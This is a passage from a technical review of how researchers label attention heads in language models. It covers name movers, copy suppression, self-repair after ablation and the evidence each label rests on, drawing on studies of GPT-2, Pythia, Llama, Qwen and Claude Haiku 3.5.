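where each $\bar{e}$ is the component's average activation on that kind of word. A component that responds to all names equally has a value near zero, because repetition makes no difference to it. A component that responds equally to any repeated word also has a value near zero, because the two brackets cancel. Only a component that responds more to repetition in names than in other words has a clearly positive value. Running the same comparison on L8H6's attention would show whether "repeated name" or "repeated word" describes it better.

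### A stage of training when repetition helps a name

Small models go through a stage in training when repetition has the opposite effect. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied the Pythia models, whose developers released 154 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of each model. At first, the models choose between "Mary" and "John" at about chance level. They then favor "John", the wrong answer, and later get nearly every prompt right.

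At its lowest point, which Dahiya and Blondin call the floor, the 160-million-parameter (160M) model preferred the right name in 31.7% of prompts. The floor was 29.3% for the 410M model and 36.3% for the 1B model. It came within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps. Meanwhile, the 160M model kept getting better at predicting ordinary text, with its loss falling from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

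At this stage the models rarely predict either name, so the result is about which of two unlikely words is more probable. In the 160M model, "John" had an average probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%, and the most likely next token was neither name in nearly 99% of prompts.

The preference is consistent, though. It appeared in nine more training runs of the 160M model with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, with accuracy at the floor averaging 27.7%. It was even stronger on 34 hand-written sentences with more varied grammar, where accuracy at the floor was between 3% and 15%.

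### Do the early heads copy a name or favour repetition?

Two labels could explain the early preference for "John". Some heads might copy names from earlier in the sentence, where "John" appears twice, or they might favour whichever name is repeated. Dahiya and Blondin ran experiments to distinguish between these explanations.

They first looked for heads that pushed the model toward the wrong answer. They replaced the output of one head at a time and selected those whose replacement shifted the model toward the right name. This gave 21 of the 144 heads in the 160M model, 17 of 384 in the 410M model and 22 of 128 in the 1B model. They fixed these sets before running the main tests, which used other names and templates.

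Replacing a head's output with its output on another prompt can be misleading, because the other prompt has names of its own. If the new output promotes "Alice", "John" may rank lower for that reason alone. Dahiya and Blondin therefore averaged each head's output at END over many prompts without a repeated name, in both name orders, and used that average as the replacement, a method they call control-mean replacement.

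They also used a stricter measure than the logit difference. The three-name margin is

$$\text{margin}_3 = \ell(IO) - \max\{\ell(S), \ell(ALT)\}$$

where $\ell$ is a name's logit and ALT is a third name that isn't in the prompt. The logit difference rises whenever "John" falls, even if "Alice" now scores higher than both. The three-name margin rises only if "Mary" gains on whichever of the other two is ahead.

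Control-mean replacement raised the logit difference at every floor, by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model. In a separately trained copy of the 160M model, it rose by 0.18. The three-name margin also rose in all four models, but its confidence interval excluded zero only in the official 160M and 410M models. So the heads favoured "John" over "Mary", but it is less certain that removing their contribution helped "Mary" against names in general.

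To test whether these heads copied a name, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the value vectors at the first "John" with those from a prompt that had the other name there. The prompt still repeated "John", and S2 stayed the same. Heads that favour whichever name repeats should have kept supporting "John", while heads that copy should have switched to the new name.

They switched. In the 160M model, the logit of "John" fell by 2.03 and that of the substituted name rose by 2.26. The changes at the other floors were smaller but in the same direction, and the three-name margin rose reliably in all of them. The label "copying heads" passes this well-designed contrastive test. But the researchers changed each set of heads together, so the result doesn't show that every head in a set copies.

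They also compared the chosen sets with 200 other sets, matched on six features including attention to each name and output size. This is a much better control than random heads. In the official 160M model, replacing the chosen heads raised the logit difference by 1.09, while the matched sets had effects between −0.02 and 0.06. In the separately trained copy, the effects were almost equal, at 0.319 for the chosen heads and 0.316 for the best matched set.

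### Is a repeated name worth more than two mentions?

The swap leaves open whether the model also gives "John" a bonus for matching an earlier name. Dahiya and Blondin tested this by putting a name at S1 only, at S2 only, at both or at neither, and measuring its logit each time:

$$I = z_{11} - z_{10} - z_{01} + z_{00}$$

The first subscript of $z$ is 1 if the name is at S1, and the second is 1 if it is at S2. Suppose a mention at S1 alone adds 2 to the logit and a mention at S2 alone adds 1. Without a bonus for matching, both together should add 3 and $I$ should be zero. A bonus would make $I$ positive.

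It was negative at every floor (−1.05 in the 160M model, −0.80 in the 410M model and −0.34 in the 1B model), so two mentions together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. The second mention still raised the logit for "John", which fell by 0.68 in the 160M model when the researchers replaced that mention with a third name. Ordinary copying from two places explains the preference without any special response to repetition, so "favours repeated names" would be the wrong label here.

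Dahiya and Blondin found a direction in the residual stream at S2 that distinguished repeated names from new ones. Accuracy fell from 31.7% to as low as 23% as they removed more of this information, which suggests that it was not causing the wrong preference. A researcher who had found the direction but not tested removing it might have blamed it for the mistake.

### The suppressing head arrives later

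In the fully trained models, Dahiya and Blondin looked for the head whose replacement most reduced the preference for the correct name. They found L8H9 in the 160M model, L12H12 in the 410M model and L11H0 in the 1B model. Each attends from END to the second "John" and lowers John's logit. They then traced these heads back through training.

At the 160M model's lowest point during training, L8H9 put 0.9% of its attention on the second "John" and had almost no direct effect on the "John" logit. A thousand steps later, as the model began to recover, the head put 85% of its attention there. By the end of training, it put 93% there.

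To test whether this change could explain the recovery, they copied the trained head's weights into the same head at the floor and left the rest of the early model alone:

| Model | Attention to S2, floor | Attention to S2, end | Logit difference at floor | With transplanted head | At end of training | Share of improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.9% | 93% | −0.75 | 0.85 | 3.79 | 35% |
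| 410M | 6% | 34% | −0.70 | 1.88 | 3.09 | 68% |
| 1B | 1% | 53% | −0.54 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 41% |

Transplanting one head was enough to reverse the preference in all three models. Transplanting eight random heads together changed the gap by between −5% and 11%, so importing trained weights doesn't help in general. Multiplying the early head's own output by 16 didn't bring either of the two models tested up to chance, which suggests that L8H9 and L12H12 learned to do something new rather than the same thing more strongly.

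The transplant supports a causal label such as "suppresses John's name", but this differs from S-inhibition as Wang and colleagues defined it, in which heads change where the name movers attend. The evidence for L8H9 concerns its direct effect on the logit of the name it attends to, which makes it more like a negative name mover. Both kinds of head make "John" less likely, so a label like "inhibition head" could easily be applied to both.

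It is also unclear how much of L8H9's attention to the second "John" depends on repetition. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of the model's first MLP with its output on a prompt where no name repeats, that attention fell from 93% to 68%. Some of it therefore depends on early information about repetition. The rest may depend on John being the subject or the latest name, or on information about repetition that reaches the head by another route.

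### Roles that change during training

A head's effect can change during training, even if its label sounds permanent. In the released 160M model, the copying heads that did harm at the floor eventually became useful as a group. The information at the second "John" also went from harmful to useful. Replacing it with random numbers in layers 3 to 5 raised the logit difference from −0.75 to 0.17 at the floor, but lowered it from 3.79 to −0.34 at the end of training.

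The head numbers don't carry over between training runs either. In two separately trained versions of GPT-2 small, Dahiya and Blondin found that information about repetition did harm before the suppressing head became active, but that head was L10H10 in one version and L10H7 in the other. The well-known copy suppression head in the original GPT-2 small is also L10H7, but its weights come from a different training run. A label therefore applies to a head in one trained model, not to every head with the same number.

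The study follows heads through training, so it comes close to the kind of evidence needed for a claim about purpose. It doesn't explain why copying develops first. Suppression may be useful only once there is something to suppress, or the order may depend on the training text. Testing these explanations would require changing that text or interfering with copying during training.

The full account of copying and suppression applies only to the three main Pythia models. Larger Pythia models, up to 12B, and OLMo-1B, from another family, also preferred the repeated name early in training. Replacing the information at S2 or changing the name there also helped these models early in training and hurt them later, but Dahiya and Blondin did not trace the individual heads in these models.

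### Repeating a whole sentence

Other experiments repeat the words around the answer instead of the answer itself. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall the fact and answer "Apple", or copy from the prompt and answer "Google". GPT-2 small favoured the copied answer in 96% of 10,000 prompts.

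The name movers L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 favoured "Google", while the negative name movers L10H7 and L11H10 lowered its logit. Both groups attended to "Google". These results fit the original labels if "name" includes companies and countries as well as people. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the two negative heads' attention to "Google" by five, the share of factual answers rose from 4% to 50%.

But the prompt repeats almost an entire sentence, so the model may only be continuing a repeated string. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main results and then replaced the second sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". "Google" still occurs once, but the words before the blank no longer match the words before "Google".

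In GPT-2 small, switching to the question format raised the share of factual answers from 5% to just under 50% without any change to the heads, which made it about as effective as amplifying the two negative name movers. The two sets of prompts aren't perfectly matched, because the researchers filtered them separately and added new examples to the question set. Still, a difference this large suggests that much of the apparent strength of copying came from the repeated sentence.

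Combining the question format with the amplified heads left only 175 copied answers out of 4,329. But about 1,400 answers were now neither the fact nor the word in the prompt. This supports the view that the negative name movers make the copied word less likely without promoting the fact, since making "Google" less likely can lead the model to answer with any other word.

With the heads amplified, the share of factual answers also depended on the prompt's opening word, ranging from 31% with "Review" to 50% with "Validate". A measurement of what these heads can do therefore depends partly on a word unrelated to the label.

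Repetition was also a confound in the original dataset. More than half of its prompts were about vehicles or electronics, and most of these asked which company made a product. The product's name often contained the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". In these prompts, the "factual" answer occurs twice and the false one once, so a head that copies from the product's name would look as if it recalled a fact. Dotsinski and colleagues found that amplifying L10H7 and L11H10 made factual answers the majority only in these two categories and in internet and telecoms.

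They repeated the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model with far more parameters than GPT-2 small, and found much less specialisation. Only one head, L27H20, strongly favoured the copied answer. Switching it off, or amplifying the two heads that most favoured the fact, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. The task may be spread over more heads in this model. But the researchers may also have missed specialised heads that act through later layers, because they found their candidates by converting each head's output directly into logits, a method that can be unreliable in larger models.

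## Do the labels hold outside the task that produced them?

When researchers test a head outside the task that gave it its name, the label usually applies only partly. The word for the operation, such as "mover", tends to apply more widely than the word for the material used in the original task, such as "name". In one case, wider testing led researchers to replace the whole label.

### From "negative name mover" to "copy suppression"

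Wang and colleagues called L10H7 in GPT-2 small a negative name mover because it attends to names and lowers their logits. They guessed that it helps the model hedge. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied the same head on ordinary web text and described its main role in three steps:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a word that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
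2. L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

This description isn't specific to names. In an IOI prompt, the name movers predict "Mary", so L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. If the new label is right, the head should do the same for other predicted words.

McDougall and colleagues first looked at the 5% of predictions that L10H7 affected most, which account for half of the head's reduction in the model's loss. They counted a case as copy suppression if a word from the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions before layer 10, among the two words that L10H7 attended to most, and among the ten words whose logits L10H7 lowered most. In a sample of these predictions, 80% met all three conditions.

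They then tested the label on the head's weights. For step 3, they calculated

$$W_U\,W_{OV}\,E$$

where $E$ contains a vector for every token in the vocabulary, taken after the model's first MLP, and $W_U$ converts the head's output into logits. Each column shows how all the logits change when the head attends to one particular token. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most, out of about 50,000. The head did much the same on real text. When it put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

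The test of step 2 was whether a prediction of "love" makes the head attend to "love" rather than to another word. For each token, the vector that represents a prediction of that token was used as the query and compared with the keys of all tokens. The predicted token's own key matched best in 95.72% of cases.

A duplicate token head might pass this test too. GPT-2 small uses the same starting vector for "love" as an input and "love" as a prediction, so a head that matches identical words could appear to match predicted ones. To separate these labels, McDougall and colleagues replaced the query with the vector for "love" as an input, taken after the first MLP. The match became much weaker for L10H7, whereas the duplicate token head L3H0 matched the input better than the prediction. This is a good contrastive test because the two labels imply different results and the researchers also ran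 it on a head that fits the rival label.

### How much of the head does the new label explain?

McDougall and colleagues next removed everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. At each position, they kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicted most strongly there. From that output, they kept only the part that lowers the token's own logit. They measured the result as

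$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}}$$

where $D$ is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the altered model's predictions are from the original ones. $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the divergence when only copy suppression remains, and $D_{\text{ablated}}$ is the divergence when an average replaces the head's whole direct effect on the logits. The answer was 76.9%.

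Some of the remaining 23.1% may be copy suppression rather than a second function, because the test kept only the head's effect on the exact token it attended to. L10H7 often suppresses related forms of a word even more than the word itself. After "prisons", for example, it can suppress "prison". In 42% of the cases with strong attention, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but wasn't first, and in 90% of those cases the most suppressed token was a related form.

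In another respect, the label is too broad. Many of the tokens L10H7 does not suppress are function words, such as "of", "the" and "their". It would be more accurate to say that the head suppresses predicted repetitions of most content words and words closely related to them.

The 76.9% figure also depends on the measure. When McDougall and colleagues measured the size of the head's effect on the loss for each prediction, whether helpful or harmful, copy suppression explained only 45% of it. In the same test, copy suppression also explained more than half of the effect of many other late heads, although L10H7 scored highest. A score above 50% is therefore weak evidence that a head does copy suppression.

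The evidence is less complete for step 2 than for step 3. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recalculated L10H7's attention using only how strongly the model predicted each token. This preserved 25% of the head's effect. Allowing for related words and adding a learned adjustment for each token raised the figure to 61%. In 39 of the 57 worst failures, the head attended most to a capitalized word, so the test may have missed some suppression of names. But even in IOI prompts, L10H7's attention depends slightly more on other information from the name movers than on the predicted name. The researchers don't know what that information is.

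The new label doesn't rule out hedging. L10H7 reduces the model's overconfidence more than any other head, as Wang and colleagues' guess would predict. Reducing overconfidence could be the reason the head formed, or a side effect of suppressing repeated words. Dahiya and Blondin found that copying comes before suppression in the Pythia models, which fits the side-effect explanation but doesn't establish it.

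### One behaviour with two task names

Copy suppression also explains a behaviour outside IOI. Earlier researchers had found heads that do the opposite of induction heads. When a sequence repeats, these heads lower the logit of the token that came next the first time. McDougall and colleagues call them "anti-induction" heads and suspected that they were suppressing the induction heads' prediction, just as L10H7 suppresses the name movers' prediction in IOI.

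"Copy Suppression: Comprehensively Understanding an Attention Head" reports scores for heads from several model families on IOI and on repeated random sequences. Among heads with positive scores on both tasks, the two scores were strongly correlated, and in GPT-2 small L10H7 ranked first on both. Researchers would have called L10H7 an anti-induction head if they had studied only the random sequences, or a negative name mover if they had studied only IOI. Each label describes what the head does on one task but would not have predicted what it does on the other.

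In the published version of their paper, McDougall and colleagues (2024) also found copy suppression heads in Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The effect was weaker in these models, and some heads did only anti-induction or only copy suppression. The researchers report that the mechanism behind IOI did not carry over to larger models, and they have not determined how suppression works in them. "Copy suppression" is therefore a well-tested label for L10H7, but for heads in larger models it mostly describes a similar effect.

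### Three heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) built a tool that displays a head's attention across many documents. They used it to compare task labels with heads' attention on ordinary text in a much larger model, Claude Haiku 3.5.

One of the heads already had the label "line width" from a study of how the model decides where to break a line of text. It attends from one line break to the previous one and helps calculate the length of the line. On ordinary text, it also does two unrelated things. The model splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. It does the same with long words that the model splits, such as "interpretability", which becomes "interpret" and "ability".

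These could all be examples of one rule that isn't obvious from the words. To check, Luger and colleagues looked at the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they vary most. In all three, the examples formed separate clusters for years, words and line breaks. They treat this method as a way to suggest hypotheses, not as proof, but the result supports their view that the head has three behaviours, only one of which is described by the label "line width head".

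Even a correct label can leave out a limit on when it applies. Judging by the pieces a year is split into, the head should respond to all years from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They hadn't noticed this limit in the example texts or in their analysis of what drives the head's attention, and they don't explain it.

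The "answer selection" head turned out to be more general than its label. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked the model a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended and found heads that attend to the option the model has internally marked as correct. When they moved this mark to a wrong option, the model's answer changed. They also warned that they named the heads for their role on that prompt and did not expect them to have only that role elsewhere.

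The texts that most strongly activated the answer selection head included no multiple-choice questions. The head was also active when the model had to classify the sentiment of a text or continue a dialogue between two speakers. In the examples that Luger and colleagues studied, it attended to and copied content that the model had marked as relevant. Unlike the line width head's activity, its activity did not form separate clusters. The researchers think the head probably has a single behaviour, which helps the model repeat something from earlier in the text.

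The old label is too narrow, but this broader description is harder to test and the evidence for it is still weak. "Selects the correct answer" gives a clear prediction about a quiz question, but "attends to relevant content" could fit almost any result unless someone first defines what is relevant. Luger and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have a hypothesis precise enough to check against every example.

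### The head that attends to the odd one out

Luger and colleagues tested a third head more thoroughly. On ordinary text, it attended mostly between places, with some people and sports teams, but the pattern was hard to describe. In one text, it attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for, which does not fit well with the idea that the head attends to related things.

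This suggested the opposite label, that the head attends to things that don't belong together. To compare the two labels, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each named five cities and said that all were in one country, although one was somewhere else. The country's name should attend most to one of its own cities if the head attends to related places, and to the foreign city if it attends to the odd one out. It attended most to the foreign city in 98% of the sentences, compared with the 20% expected if the head ranked the five cities at random.

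The result could also fit a salience label, because Madrid stands out in a list of French cities and the head might attend to any surprising item, whatever country the sentence names. A matched control would keep the list of four French cities and Madrid but change "France" to "Spain" at the end. Attention should then move to the French cities if the odd-one-out label is right, or stay on Madrid if the salience label is right.

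Luger and colleagues didn't report this control, but they addressed the same problem by testing the head's weights. They calculated queries from short phrases about countries and keys from separate sentences about single cities, so no city could stand out from a list. The average cosine similarity between a country's query and its own cities' keys was −0.47, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). For cities in other countries, it was 0.01. Before the head's weights were applied, the residual stream vectors for a country and its own cities were slightly similar, at 0.17. The head's weights therefore reverse the relationship, which is strong evidence that salience isn't the whole explanation.

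The researchers then returned to an example that had puzzled them. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the odd-one-out head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", which has no connection to either country. An earlier head had attended from this "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written information about Zambia at the position of the "a". The odd-one-out head could therefore match "Ivory Coast" against Zambia without attending to any word about Zambia.

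If this explanation is right, attention should fall when the two places match. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced it from 0.87 to 0.08, and replacing it with Zambia's capital, Lusaka, reduced it to 0.10. But any change to the text might reduce attention. Luger and colleagues also tried the 51 other African countries, for which the median was 0.27. The fairest comparison, 0.08 for Zambia against 0.27 for a typical other country, supports the label, but much less strongly than the fall from 0.87 does. Most of that fall would also have happened with another country, so Ivory Coast must have drawn extra attention for some reason the label doesn't explain.

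The label also fits ordinary text less well than it fits the 185 sentences. Some of the head's strongest examples have nothing to do with places, and in others all the places come from the same region. The head follows the rule on the sentences designed to test it, but the rule doesn't fully describe the head. Luger and colleagues call the rule "same-set suppression", which could also cause confusion because suppression here means that the head attends less to matching places, while L10H7 suppresses a word by lowering its logit.

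### Do name movers move only names?

Mover heads are also useful when the answer isn't a person's name. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects, using GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small did too badly on Colored Objects. A typical prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. A worked example before it shows the model that the answer should be a colour.

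The study used path patching to find the most important heads for each task. Of the 32 heads that appeared in either circuit, 25 (78%) appeared in both. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of the same sizes would share only about two heads. However, heads that matter for many tasks would raise the overlap even if they did something different in each.

The main mover heads were among those shared. L15H14 and L16H15 copied people's names in IOI and colours in Colored Objects, so the study calls them "mover heads". GPT-2 small's name movers also copy the letters of acronyms and the names of companies, so "name" is too narrow for them as well. It is less clear how far "mover" extends, because the answer appears in the prompt in all these tasks. Nobody has tested a name mover across ordinary text as thoroughly as McDougall and colleagues tested L10H7.

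The heads that guide the movers differ more between the two tasks. In IOI, three inhibition heads steer the movers away from the repeated name. In Colored Objects, three other heads, called content gatherers, collect information from the question and steer the movers toward the right colour. When the researchers stopped the last position from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as choosing one of the three colours at random.

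The inhibition heads were still active in Colored Objects, but their output didn't help, and replacing it improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%. One of them, L12H3, attended to all the colour words although no colour in the question appeared twice, so its attention doesn't depend entirely on repetition. The label "inhibition head" might still describe what these heads can do, but in this task they received no useful information about what to inhibit.

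The researchers tested this by forcing the inhibition heads to attend to the two wrong colours. They did the same with L19H1, a negative mover head, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to.

| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| Both | 93.7% |

The higher accuracy is not very surprising, because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose the wrong colours. L12H3 also affects the logits directly, so it could have helped without influencing the mover heads. The changes in the mover heads are better evidence. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Both changes are what we would expect from "inhibition", and they occurred on a task with no names and no repeated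 answer.

The same study shows that a shared label can hide a difference between models. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers attend to all the names and make the correct answer less likely. In GPT-2 medium, L19H1, the most important head for the logit difference, attends only to the second "John" in an IOI prompt and lowers that name's logit, which makes the correct answer more likely. "Negative mover" describes the output of both kinds of head, but they affect the task in opposite ways because they attend to different names.

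### Disambiguation heads in a larger model

Some heads fit a broad label even when the wording changes. Rivière and Trott found "disambiguation" heads in Pythia-14M that mostly failed their tests, but they had more success with Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads instead of 24. Several heads in the larger model still attended from an ambiguous noun to the clue to its meaning when a phrase such as "sort of" separated the two, and when the clue was a verb instead of an adjective. Eleven heads attended to the clue more than they normally attended to the previous word.

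Rivière and Trott combined these results into one score and ablated the six heads that scored highest. As a control, they ablated other heads from the same layers. They measured how well the distance between the model's two vectors for a word like "lamb" predicted people's ratings of how related its two meanings were.

Ablating the heads that fit the label better had less effect. In Pythia-14M, ablating the two original heads reduced this measure by about a fifth more than ablating the control heads did. In Pythia-410M, the extra reduction was about one-thirtieth as large in absolute terms, and it disappeared in the layer that separated the meanings best. Other heads in the larger model may perform the same function, so the ablation doesn't refute the label, but the evidence for the label in that model comes mainly from attention patterns.

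All the test nouns were ambiguous, so the test doesn't rule out that the heads attend from any noun to the word that describes it. Rivière and Trott suggest comparing "marinated lamb" with "marinated pork", because "pork" has only one meaning. If the heads attend to "marinated" equally in both, "modifier head" would be a better label than "disambiguation head".

### The same label in another training run

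A label that holds across tasks may still apply to a different head after the model is retrained. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied previous token heads in four Pythia models, from 14M to 410M parameters, each trained nine times with only the random seed changed. Trott measured how much each head attended to the previous token in ten English stories, at 16 points in training.

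Strong attention to the previous token appeared around step 1,000 in all of them. The curves for runs of the same model size were almost identical, with an average correlation of 0.99. Larger models developed the behaviour slightly earlier and more strongly. But the heads appeared in different places. In Pythia-14M, the strongest head was in the third layer in some runs and the fourth in others.

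Trott distinguishes five ways heads in two models might correspond: they might have the same function, sit in a similar position, develop at the same time, interact with other parts in the same way, or have similar weights. Only the first is necessary for saying that they do the same job, and Trott did not test it. The results show that heads with the same attention pattern form reliably, but not that the models use them for the same purpose.

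### The same label in models from different developers

Researchers have also applied the IOI labels to other model families. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) lists 11 name movers and 6 S-inhibition heads in BLOOM-560M, and 6 name movers and 8 S-inhibition heads in Qwen2-0.5B. Such lists show that researchers can find candidates for the labels in many models, but they don't measure how much each model relies on those heads.

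*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested this in three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model, which processes each token with only a few of its many MLP blocks. Xu used IOI prompts in both name orders and selected heads by their attention from the last position. Heads that attended much more to IO than to the subject counted as name mover candidates, and heads that attended more to the subject counted as S-inhibition candidates. Xu then ablated the top five of each, as well as the previous token heads.

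The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of prompts where the top prediction was the correct name. The numbers in brackets are averages for ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover candidates | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| S-inhibition candidates | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |
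| Previous token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |

All three models ranked the correct name above the repeated one in nearly every prompt, but they depended on different heads. In Pythia 1B, one candidate head attended about 20 times as much to IO as to the subject, a higher ratio than any head in the other two models. Yet removing it and four similar heads slightly improved the results. Removing the previous token heads nearly eliminated correct answers. The same ablation had no effect on the model's accuracy in a task about comparing years, so it hadn't broken the model in general.

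Xu concludes that the name mover candidates in Pythia 1B correlate with the right answer but don't cause it. That may be too strong, because other heads can compensate when researchers remove a group. Removing the name mover and S-inhibition candidates together lowered the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, so the wrong name got the higher logit. The name mover candidates may therefore matter when the S-inhibition candidates are missing.

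The choice of measure also matters. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition candidates hardly changed the top prediction, but it reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. The model still gave the right answer, but by a much smaller margin, so accuracy alone would suggest that these heads have almost no effect.

Xu's labels also rest on less evidence than the original ones, because Xu selected heads only by where they attend. The experiment therefore tests whether attention patterns alone can identify the heads that matter, and in these models they often can't.

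In a fourth task, the model read where two people live and then had to complete a sentence about one of them. In Pythia 1B, Xu selected the five heads that attended most to the right city, which someone could easily have called "fact retrieval heads". Removing all five raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, and removing any one of them also improved the results. The heads attended to the wrong city almost as much as to the right one, and four of the five attended mainly to the first token of the text.

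Xu also reports that GPT-2 small prefers the correct name in only 57% of IOI prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues found 99.3% with very similar sentences. Something about Xu's test of that model must have been different, which casts some doubt on the set-up. The problem doesn't seem to affect the three larger models, which did well before any ablation. But Xu had only one training run of each, so another run of Pythia 1B might depend on its name movers after all.

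## What do removing a head and transplanting its output show about its label?

Removing a head shows whether the model needs it, and transplanting its output into another prompt shows whether that output has the same effect there. Neither result is enough to settle the head's label. Removing all three name movers from GPT-2 small hardly makes it worse at choosing "Mary", and some heads that a model clearly needs produce output that doesn't have the same effect in a new prompt.

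### What happens when the name movers are gone

The logit difference fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, because the eight backup name movers took over. In the intact model, those eight had behaved in quite different ways:

| Heads | Behaviour before the ablation |
|---|---|
| L9H0, L10H1, L10H6, L10H10 | Much like name movers |
| L10H2, L11H9 | Attended equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and copied both |
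| L11H2 | Attended more to the first "John" and copied it |
| L9H7 | Attended to the second "John" |

The paper's description of L9H7 is inconsistent. The main text has it copying "John", while an appendix says that it "writes negatively".

The negative name movers changed too. After the ablation they lowered the logit of "Mary" less, and L10H7 even began to favour the right answer. McDougall and colleagues calculated how much each later head contributed to this self-repair:

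$$\text{share of head } c = \frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

Here $x_c$ is the head's direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation, $y_c$ is its contribution afterwards, and the sum covers all the heads after the ablated ones. L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Both are copy suppression heads, and without the name movers they have less of a prediction to suppress.

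These invented numbers show how the repair can add up:

| Heads | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 4.0 | 0 |
| Negative name movers | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Backup name movers | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Everything else | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Logit difference** | **3.5** | **3.3** |

The model loses 4.0 and recovers 3.8. Of that 3.8, 1.5 (39%) comes from heads that never copy "Mary" and only suppress that name less than before.

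The backup heads respond differently. McDougall and colleagues worked out from the model's weights that when a name mover copies a name, the backup heads attend less to that name. Without the name movers, they attend to it more and copy it. To test whether the backup heads respond to the predicted name itself, the researchers removed only the part of the name movers' output that raises the logit of "Mary" and fed the result into the later heads' queries. Most backup heads hardly changed, so something else in the name movers' output must normally reduce their attention to the name, and nobody has identified it.

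Dropout, which Wang and colleagues suggested as the reason for backup heads, can't explain all of the self-repair. McDougall and colleagues also found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout.

### Why the size of the drop doesn't settle the label

The 5% drop is consistent with the label "name mover", which means that these heads copy names to the output, not that the model has no other way to do so. Wang and colleagues describe a model with two identical circuits that needs only one of them, so removing either changes nothing, although both perform the task. To test "name mover", a researcher should measure a head's direct effect on the logits while the other heads stay frozen, and by that measure the three heads had large effects. The small drop does refute a stronger label, such as "the heads that GPT-2 small needs to choose the right name".

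A large drop can also mislead, because the model may need the head for something broader than the label says. Philip Quirke describes an example in Qwen2.5-7B in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (June 2026). Removing head L23H12 lowered the score of correct arithmetic answers more than it affected other tasks, which made "arithmetic head" seem like a reasonable name. But when Quirke checked which answers the model gave, it had lost about 9% of its arithmetic answers and up to 10% on other questions, mainly ones about times.

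### Quirke's four kinds of evidence

Researchers often give a head a role when removing it does damage, when its output contains information about the task, and when putting the output back repairs the damage. Quirke tested whether such heads also pass a harder test, in which their output has to work in a different prompt. He distinguishes four properties:

- **Necessity:** removing the head damages one task more than others.
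- **Decodability:** a simple classifier can tell from the head's output which task the prompt sets.
- **Same-prompt repair:** after an ablation, restoring the head's original output restores the answer.
- **Cross-prompt transfer:** the head's output from one prompt makes the model carry out that prompt's computation in another.

He gave instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B questions about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times, with questions about facts as a control. For each model and task, he set one head's output to zero at a time and ranked the heads by the damage to that task minus the largest damage to any other. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, zeroing the five highest-ranked heads together damaged their own task clearly more than the others.

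A classifier could also identify the type of question from the outputs of the selected sets, with an accuracy of 76% to 93%. However, some of the strongest patterns in those outputs reflected wording or answer strings rather than the computation the question required.

For the repair test, Quirke zeroed a head's output everywhere, then restored it only at the words of the prompt or only at the answer. This shows where the head's output matters. L23H12, for instance, mattered almost entirely at the answer, where restoring its output repaired all the damage.

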